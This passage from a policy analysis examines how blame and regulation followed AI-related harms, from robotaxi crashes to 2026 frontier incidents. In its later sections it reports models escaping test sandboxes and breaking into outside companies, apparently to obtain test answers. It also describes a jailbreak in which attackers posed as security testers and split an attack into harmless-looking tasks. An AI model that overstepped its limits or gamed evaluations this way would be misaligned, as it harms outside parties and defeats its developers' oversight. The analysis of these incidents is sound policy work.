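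In a useful experiment, researchers would describe the same disaster to all participants but vary its cause, such as a criminal user or a model that acted on its own. They would then ask participants whether they support banning the product and, separately, whether they support halting training, and repeat both questions six months later.

### Blame after three road accidents

Prosecutors, regulators and juries have already had to consider who is to blame for crashes involving self-driving cars. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had also turned off the emergency braking system that came with the car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez,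 was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but had been streaming a television show on a phone.

The investigators named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an automated system the way the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

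Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its tests eight days after the accident, and the company sold its self-driving division in 2020. But the governor did not stop Waymo, Google's sister company, which opened a paid robotaxi service near Phoenix in December 2018.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had no safety driver to blame when one of its robotaxis hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human driver had hit her first, thrown her into the robotaxi's path and fled. The robotaxi stopped after hitting her, but then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly on the grounds that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the part of the video with the dragging. General Motors stopped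 funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Waymo kept driving in the same city throughout, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand to Los Angeles. The state treated the accident as evidence about Cruise, not about driverless cars in general. An AI developer that concealed evidence after a disaster might similarly draw most of the anger, and its competitors would have good reason to encourage that.

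In the third case, a jury explicitly divided the fault. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for a dropped phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee was solely to blame, but in August 2025 the Miami jury assigned 67% of the fault to him and 33% to Tesla.

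Tesla nevertheless owed $243 million. The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and Tesla's one-third share came to $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla’s posttrial motions* (2026). A company can therefore bear less than half of the fault and still pay enough to change how it designs and advertises a product.

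The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla in July, asking the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would be about $129 million for Tesla's share. A coalition of business groups filed a similar brief the same day.

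In all three accidents, the machine failed at something a competent driver does well, so the obvious fix is to develop a better machine. The same is true of some other AI failures, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot's poor response to a suicidal user. If an AI system caused a disaster because it was too good at something, such as breaking into computers, critics would have a much stronger argument against training more capable models.

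### One attacker, several companies' tools

Hackers have already used AI to break into computers, and so far it has been hard to blame any one model. On September 30, 2026, news emerged of a series of attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker took customers' data, including names, incomes and borrowing histories. The breaches reportedly affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

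The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to someone who was probably a Chinese speaker and wanted money. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, summarizes what it found about the attacker's tools:

- ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches for ways into computer systems, did much of the work.
- ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.
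- The attacker also used models from Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, and from Elon Musk's xAI.
- Those two models ran inside Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic.

That makes four AI companies, not counting the makers of ARTEX, and each could say that the attacker would have managed without its help. The attacker was also hard to identify. The attacker had asked for help with a résumé that mentioned a Chinese university, but gave two inconsistent ages. Most of the internet addresses that police found served only to hide the attacker's tracks.

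South Korean politicians turned to the banks, which they could hold to account. A parliamentary committee summoned the heads of the five largest to answer for security lapses. Customers may have blamed the banks too. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at those five banks fell by about 3% in 11 days, although some of that money might have moved anyway.

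The main policy under discussion would also increase the use of AI. South Korean banks must keep their internal systems separate from outside networks, which makes it difficult for them to use AI services. The country's chief financial regulator said the only way to prevent AI attacks was to defend with AI, and that the government was considering easing the separation rules. Officials had been discussing this since June, so the attacks strengthened an existing proposal. Giving defenders more AI is a reasonable response if nobody can recall the models that attackers use, but it also gives developers new customers.

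### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. People offered explanations well before the facts were known. *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) quoted a warning on October 30 that the theft was a sign of many AI attacks to come.

Binance reported on November 3 that the hackers had used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, then drained the money through a third engineer's. Two days later, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blamed employees' "vibe coding" in its headline, which means letting an AI write software from a plain description.

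Ori Segal, who runs a security company, gave a narrower explanation in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. On October 20, the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal considered this the only new element and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model." His company sells protection against suspicious activity in video calls, so he has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his description of the attack fits Binance's.

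Within two weeks, people had blamed the attackers' AI, the employees' AI and the company's AI, as well as North Korea, whose hackers were the main suspects. Each explanation leads to a different policy, and the best-supported one leads to better security inside companies. Although this was the largest theft of the year, there was no clear case against any particular model.

### Suspicion without evidence

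People now readily suspect AI when technology fails, as a string of outages in November 2026 showed. The outages disrupted Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, where a communications failure grounded flights for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that an attacker had caused them.

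Many people were not convinced by the official explanation. Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) mentions panic buying. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the outages increased concern about AI even though officials had investigated and found no cyberattack. A separate breach of an unclassified CIA system that month probably made the official explanation harder to believe.

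AI may have contributed indirectly. AI tools are finding software flaws faster than before, and companies rush to fix them before hackers can exploit them. These rushed fixes can cause new failures. If that is what happened, the AI worked properly and people broke something while installing the fixes, which would be hard to write a law against.

Suspicion that AI caused a disaster can put it on the political agenda, since legislators don't need proof to hold a hearing, but it is a poor basis for a lasting restriction. If a government halted AI training after an outage and investigators later blamed an ordinary software update, the industry would have a strong argument for repeal, and the next warning about AI might get less attention.

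### When blame would reach the model itself

AI companies expect a dispute over blame and are preparing for it. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. They think the most likely catastrophe is a large cyberattack, and they put much of their effort into educating members of Congress, whose laws they hope to shape afterward. The South Korean case suggests that a cyberattack is also the kind of disaster for which blame would be spread most widely.

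The public would be most likely to blame a frontier model if no human had told it to do harm. When someone has, the public can direct its anger at a criminal, and the police have someone to look for. If a system escapes during its developer's own test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 before getting into Hugging Face's systems, there are fewer people outside the company to blame. The company could still blame an employee. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

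A strong reaction would also be more likely if investigators could quickly name a single developer. To do that, they would need reliable records of which model took which actions. Open-weight models might leave none, and developers would hold most of the records for models on their own servers. But blaming a single developer can also limit the reaction, as it did with Cruise. Other developers would say their models were different, as drilling companies said about their rigs after Deepwater Horizon.

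The best answer to that objection would be evidence that the disaster depended on an ability that older and open-weight models lack. Investigators could test this by giving several models the same task under the same conditions. If the newest model broke into a copy of a power company's network in nine of ten attempts, while last year's models and the best open-weight ones never succeeded, competitors about to train equally capable models would have the same problem. A limit on training would then have a clear purpose. If an old open-weight model succeeded as often as the newest one, halting new training would do little to prevent another attack.

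Such tests would take weeks and require access to the model, which its developer might have shut down or altered since the disaster. They could show that the model had the ability, but not why it used it. Politicians would probably not wait for the results, so testing models for dangerous abilities beforehand and keeping old versions for comparison would make it much easier to blame the right thing.

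## What governments did about AI harms from 2023 to 2025

Most of the AI harms that led to official action between 2023 and 2025 were fairly easy to blame on a particular company or person. A company had leaked data, a consultant had faked a president's voice, or a start-up had offered chatbot companions to troubled teenagers. None of these harms came close to a catastrophe, but the official responses to them are the best direct record of how governments treated AI before the larger incidents of 2026.

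The times in the table run from the harm to the main binding order or law.

| Harm | Main binding response | Time | Target | Effect on training | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT leaks conversation titles, March 2023 | Italian order against OpenAI | 10 days | One company's service | Conditions on personal data | Block ended after four weeks; a court annulled a later fine |
| Fake Biden robocall, January 2024 | US ruling on AI voices in phone calls | 18 days | Callers | None | Ruling stands but is open to challenge |
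| Fake nude images of Texas schoolgirls, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | 19 months | People who post images; online platforms | None | Enforcement against platforms began in May 2026 |
| Suicide of a 14-year-old chatbot user in Florida, February 2024 | California's SB 243 | 19 months | Operators of companion chatbots | None | In force since January 2026 |
| Espionage campaign using Claude, disclosed in November 2025 | None; Congress held a hearing | – | – | None | Still no federal duty to report AI incidents in summer 2026 |

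The starting points for the deepfakes and the chatbot deaths are partly a matter of choice, since others had suffered similar harms earlier. The table uses two cases in which the victims or their families campaigned for new laws.

### Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a software flaw let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that in its order the Garante also raised concerns about the legal basis for using the data, transparency and age checks.

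This was a very strict response to a small harm. The Garante could act so quickly because the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gave it the power.

Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the Garante's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object, ask users their age and plan a better system for keeping young children out. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and cite either their consent or its own "legitimate interest" instead. The second option allowed OpenAI to keep training without asking people first, so long as their interests did not outweigh its reasons. OpenAI gave European users a form to keep their chats out of the training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws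 a ban on ChatGPT*, and ChatGPT returned on April 28.

The formal penalty took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI never had to pay, because a court suspended the fine in March 2025 in return for a financial guarantee and annulled it a year later.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that Italy should have handed its case against OpenAI to Ireland's regulator, and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. *Establish, Then Escape*, a legal commentary on the ruling, argues that Ireland may have no power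 over conduct that ended before the subsidiary existed, in which case no regulator could punish that conduct.

Other European authorities also opened investigations in 2023, but none has issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators achieved more through informal pressure. In June 2024, Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August, the regulator asked a court to stop X from using European users' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

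These are rare examples of officials halting some AI training. Neither followed an accident, and both concerned whose data went into a model rather than how capable the model could become. The companies could still train on other data.

OpenAI needed permission to resume service in Italy, just as Japan's nuclear operators needed permission to restart their reactors, but the block was short because the conditions were easy to meet. The Garante's block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which began in January 2025, was still in place more than a year later because the company had not engaged with the privacy rules. After a serious accident, a regulator might ask a developer to show that its model would never again act against instructions, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

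### The fake Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a political consultant named Steve Kramer arranged 9,581 phone calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice. The recording told Democrats to save their votes for November. Kramer had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make it with voice-cloning software.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, responded on February 8 by ruling unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on junk calls, so callers generally need a person's consent before using them. The speed of the ruling is less impressive because the agency was already considering the question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) notes that the FCC had opened an inquiry into it in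 November 2023 and that 26 state attorneys general had already sent comments. The robocall sped up a proposal that was nearly ready, as Kingdon's framework would predict.

The FCC did not need the ruling to punish Kramer. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined him $6 million under a 2009 law against faking caller ID, because the calls appeared to come from a local Democrat's number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million, and the maker of the voice-cloning software paid nothing.

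Kramer was still hard to punish. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. A federal judge later ordered him to pay three voters $7,500 each and barred him from repeating his conduct, but he said he would not pay the voters or the fine, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

The ruling on AI voices has also become less secure, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that district courts in civil cases don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the junk-call law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to argue that a copy of a real person's voice is not "artificial." Courts have begun interpreting the law themselves. In July 2026, an appeals court held that text messages are not "telephone calls" under one part of the law (Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not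 “Telephone Calls”* (2026)).

Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about the dangers of unregulated AI. If that is true, he staged a warning shot, and it led to a national rule within three weeks, though the rule covered only phone calls. The FCC was working on further AI rules when Donald Trump won the 2024 election, and has since shown signs of moving toward looser regulation.

### Sexual deepfakes

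People have used AI to put real women's faces into pornography since at least 2017. Congress did not pass a law against it until 2025, after the software had become easy enough for schoolchildren to use. In October 2023 a boy at a Texas high school made fake nude pictures of several classmates and shared them. One of the girls, then 14, spent the next year and a half campaigning for a federal law.

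The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Online platforms must remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare before the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the removal requirement on May 19, 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

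The same month, the FTC sent warnings to 12 websites that "nudify" photographs of clothed people, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026). In its template for these letters, the FTC complains that victims had no way to request the removal of images on the site, but notes that the letter is not a formal finding that the site broke the law. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes the act as covering people who post images and services that host users' content. The act does not ban the software that makes the images.

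That choice was sensible as well as convenient, because many of these tools run on open-weight image models, which nobody can recall, while a platform can delete a picture whatever software produced it. The law also faced little organized opposition. Civil liberties groups warned that people would abuse the removal process, but large technology companies supported the law, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The victims were sympathetic, the offenders were few, and no major company's business depended on the images.

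### Teenagers' deaths and companion chatbots

In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In April 2025, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself after discussing suicide at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

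Few people heard of either death until lawsuits made both public months later, along with records of the conversations. In Birkland's terms, these were not sudden events that the public and officials learned of at the same time, but the lawsuits had much the same effect by tying the issue to a date, a victim and a story.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was the main legal response, although New York had passed a simpler law that spring. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to do the following:

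- have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services
- tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it is a person
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or urging them into sexual conduct

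People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law while children's deaths were in the news, but on the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the stricter bill might lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

The companies went further than the law in some respects. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18 that November. OpenAI also adjusted its model to respond better to people in distress. This is a form of training, but it does not limit what the next model can do. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably mattered more than SB 243, because both companies announced their main changes before it took effect.

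In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported that the Garante fined Character.AI's maker €158,000 in July 2026, partly over its safeguards for minors. The fine was about 1% of the one the Garante had tried to impose on OpenAI.

### The espionage campaign using Claude

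The first four harms had little to do with the most advanced models. A cheap voice clone or an old image generator was enough to cause harm, and a companion chatbot doesn't need to be good at science or programming to do so. The fifth case is more informative about frontier AI.

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude it was helping a security company test defenses, and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, and said a few of the break-ins succeeded.

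Humans still chose the targets and supervised the campaign, so this was misuse rather than loss of control. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) draws the same distinction between this campaign and the later incident.

Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts and told the victims and the authorities. A House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and one of the company's researchers appeared at a hearing in December. The campaign reached the congressional agenda within five weeks, but no binding rule can be traced to it.

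Several things explain why so little happened. Nobody died, and the public learned of the attack only after Anthropic had stopped it. Chinese spies had been breaking into American computers for decades without AI, so it was easy to see this attack as more of the same. Anthropic also argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers made Claude valuable for defense. The situation was also very favorable to the developer, because officials had a foreign enemy to blame and the company had reported the problem itself.

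### Laws that did not need a catastrophe

The legislation that most directly addressed frontier AI development did not follow a disaster. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024, when the main evidence of catastrophic risk was expert warnings and laboratory tests. The final bill applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million, a threshold few if any models had reached.

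SB 1047 would have regulated training directly. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training.

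The legislature passed the bill over opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice.

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's follow-up bill, SB 53. It kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations but mostly replaced prohibitions with disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. All developers above the computing threshold have to publish a report when they release a new model. They also have to report critical safety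 incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

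SB 53 applies to earlier stages of AI development than any of the responses to actual harm, but it is weak. A company can train whatever it likes if it describes its precautions and follows them. The reporting duty also has gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical incident when it causes death or injury, so a model that escapes and hurts nobody may not qualify, unless it deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. Covino and colleagues judge that the July 2026 incident at OpenAI probably fell below the reporting thresholds of both states' laws and a similar Illinois law, and that a report would have required little more than a summary.

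These laws were part of a longer trend. States had enacted one AI law by 2016 and more than 131 by 2024 (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating AI*). Some state laws passed after a future disaster might therefore have passed anyway.

Concern about smaller harms may have indirectly helped the frontier laws. In 2025 the Trump administration supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and wanted to enforce it by withholding federal money. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, after Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, withdrew from a compromise. She worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians. If the moratorium had passed, California might not have risked passing SB 53 three months later. Trump tried again that December with an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

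### Would a mass-casualty disaster be different?

When officials responded to harm with a binding rule, they almost always regulated the person or company closest to the harm, as California did with robotaxis. Only privacy regulators intervened in training, and they did not limit how capable a model could be. Taken at face value, this record suggests that governments would respond to an AI disaster by restricting a product, not frontier development.

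But the rules may have been narrow because the harms were narrow. Stopping the next frontier model would not have prevented a $150 voice clone, so the robocall was no reason to restrict training, even for a government eager to do so. These cases therefore don't show whether governments were unwilling to regulate training or just had no reason to. Only the espionage campaign involved an ability that improves with each generation of models, and one attack without deaths is very little evidence.

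The speed of the responses also did not depend on how serious the harm was. As after Deepwater Horizon, agencies that already had the necessary power acted within weeks, while legislatures took 19 months even after the death of a child. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would provide officials with information after a disaster, but neither gives a regulator a general power to halt training.

The five cases are also unusual because they provoked a response. A database kept by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 a month by late 2023 (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025, *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*). These numbers include potential harms, and some of the increase must reflect greater press interest in AI. Even so, nearly all of these incidents passed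 without a new law, so small AI harms typically provoke no political reaction.

A mass-casualty event would be more likely than these cases to provoke a strong reaction because it would be sudden and nationally visible. If a frontier model had acted on its own, there might be no caller, platform or chatbot operator to regulate instead of the model. Legislators could also copy California's SB 1047, a complete bill that sets conditions on training. Both houses of the state's legislature have already passed it, so they could revive it as Germany revived its 2002 nuclear phaseout.

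## What followed the frontier AI incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a better guide to frontier AI than the earlier harms because they involved the most capable models and abilities that improve with each generation. Although nobody died in them, the US government caused a worldwide shutdown of two leading models, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its own training. Members of Congress introduced many bills, but none became law.

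| Reaction | Who acted | Target | Strictness | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order on two Claude models, June | Commerce Department | Access, including by employees | A complete halt in practice | 18 days, with some access after 14 |
| Limits on the first release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, after talks with the administration | Release | Moderate | About two weeks |
| Bills and letters after the Hugging Face break-in, from July | Congress | None yet | None | No law by early December |
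| First training pause, announced in August | OpenAI | Some training | Complete for the work it covered | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run |
| Second training pause, September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Complete | 11 days |
| Request to pause cryptography research, reported in December | National Security Agency | One subject of research | A complete halt, but not binding | Unclear |

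### The export-control order

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were two versions of the same Anthropic model. Anyone could use Fable, which had extra safeguards, while only selected users could use Mythos. Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The administration feared that hostile users would do the same.

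On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

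This was a very strict response to possible misuse. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had not received a detailed written explanation. As with Italy's block on ChatGPT, officials could act quickly because they already had the power to do so. Only days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government test new models for 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

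The export order also interrupted a small part of frontier development, because Anthropic's staff lost access to the two models along with everyone else. The order did not forbid Anthropic from training a successor, but developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, so a year-long ban on access could slow research considerably.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it also promised to give officials early access to future models and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The halt was short partly because Anthropic could meet these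 conditions. The promise of early access may outlast the order, though it concerns the release of models and depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

Five Democratic senators complained about the process in an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that the security concerns might be real, but said sudden restrictions based on secret standards would push customers toward Chinese models. One Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The senators wanted Congress to write a public framework for such decisions, so they were partly arguing for a more durable rule.

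### Bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure

OpenAI had also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. It released the model widely on July 9, at about the time one version was escaping from a test inside the company.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model to test how well they could attack computer systems. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, according to Covino and colleagues, and disclosed its role on July 21. A week later it said the models had also broken into accounts on other services.

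Covino and colleagues call this a clear warning shot and the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out a whole attack. The government's review of GPT-5.6 before its release could not have prevented the attack, because the models escaped during an internal test. The executive order's voluntary testing program also applied only before a planned release. Covino and colleagues recommend extending it to models that developers use internally.

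The political response began quickly:

- On July 23, a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation.
- The same day, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order the shutdown of dangerous models. Six other House members, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), proposed independent security audits.
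- On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter released by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).
- In early September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI.

All of this was agenda change. Some of the proposals predated the incident, as Kingdon's framework predicts. Senator Mark Warner, for example, had already proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA) test the most powerful models before release, and he cited the break-in as further proof that such testing was necessary.

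But people also used the incident to argue for fewer restrictions. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American models, the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, because analyzing an attack looks like preparing one, so the company turned to an open-weight Chinese model. Hugging Face's chief executive told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without such limits, while Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models. Both conclusions are reasonable, and neither would limit OpenAI's training of its next model.

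Other developers soon reported similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

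These incidents weakened the argument that one careless company was to blame, which had protected Waymo after the Cruise accident. That should have made an industry-wide rule easier to justify. Congress still passed none, which suggests that the main obstacle was not the question of which company was at fault.

### Why OpenAI stopped training when governments did not

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored code execution in a more secure form fairly quickly, then reviewed other work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause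 covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release.

When OpenAI published the post, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, but smaller runs continued. The company used the pause to improve its security and monitoring. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored, so the change required extra computing on an ongoing basis as well as causing a delay.

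In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It has since run frontier training without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As after the *Thresher* sinking, the pause led to lasting precautions but did not change the company's goal.

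In these pauses, OpenAI interrupted development while people could still use its existing products. NASA did the opposite in the Apollo program, when it grounded its crews but kept developing the spacecraft. No government reaction to the July incident interrupted development.

One reason is that OpenAI's staff could quickly identify the affected systems and switch them off, while officials depended on what the company chose to tell them. The administration also lacked an obvious legal tool. Its June order had relied on the risk of foreigners using a model, and that rationale doesn't fit well when a model attacks someone from inside its American developer's laboratory.

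OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that both companies were preparing to go public while trying to persuade governments that their models were safe. After the break-in, one security researcher asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. A two-week delay was a fairly small sacrifice to restore that trust, especially as the company could decide when to resume.

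Fear of the technology probably mattered too. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hoped the whole industry would slow down. This motive is hard to separate from the commercial ones, because a company worried about its reputation would also want its chief scientist to sound careful.

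The pauses are weak evidence that companies would stop for long without a law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI risked falling behind each time it paused. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which goes further than OpenAI had gone in practice.

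Voluntary action may also have made a law seem less urgent, as BP's claims fund did in 2010. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," and added that they should slow down if they wanted to. He opposed a moratorium because he thought it would make the United States lose its lead over China.

### A resignation, and another round of bills

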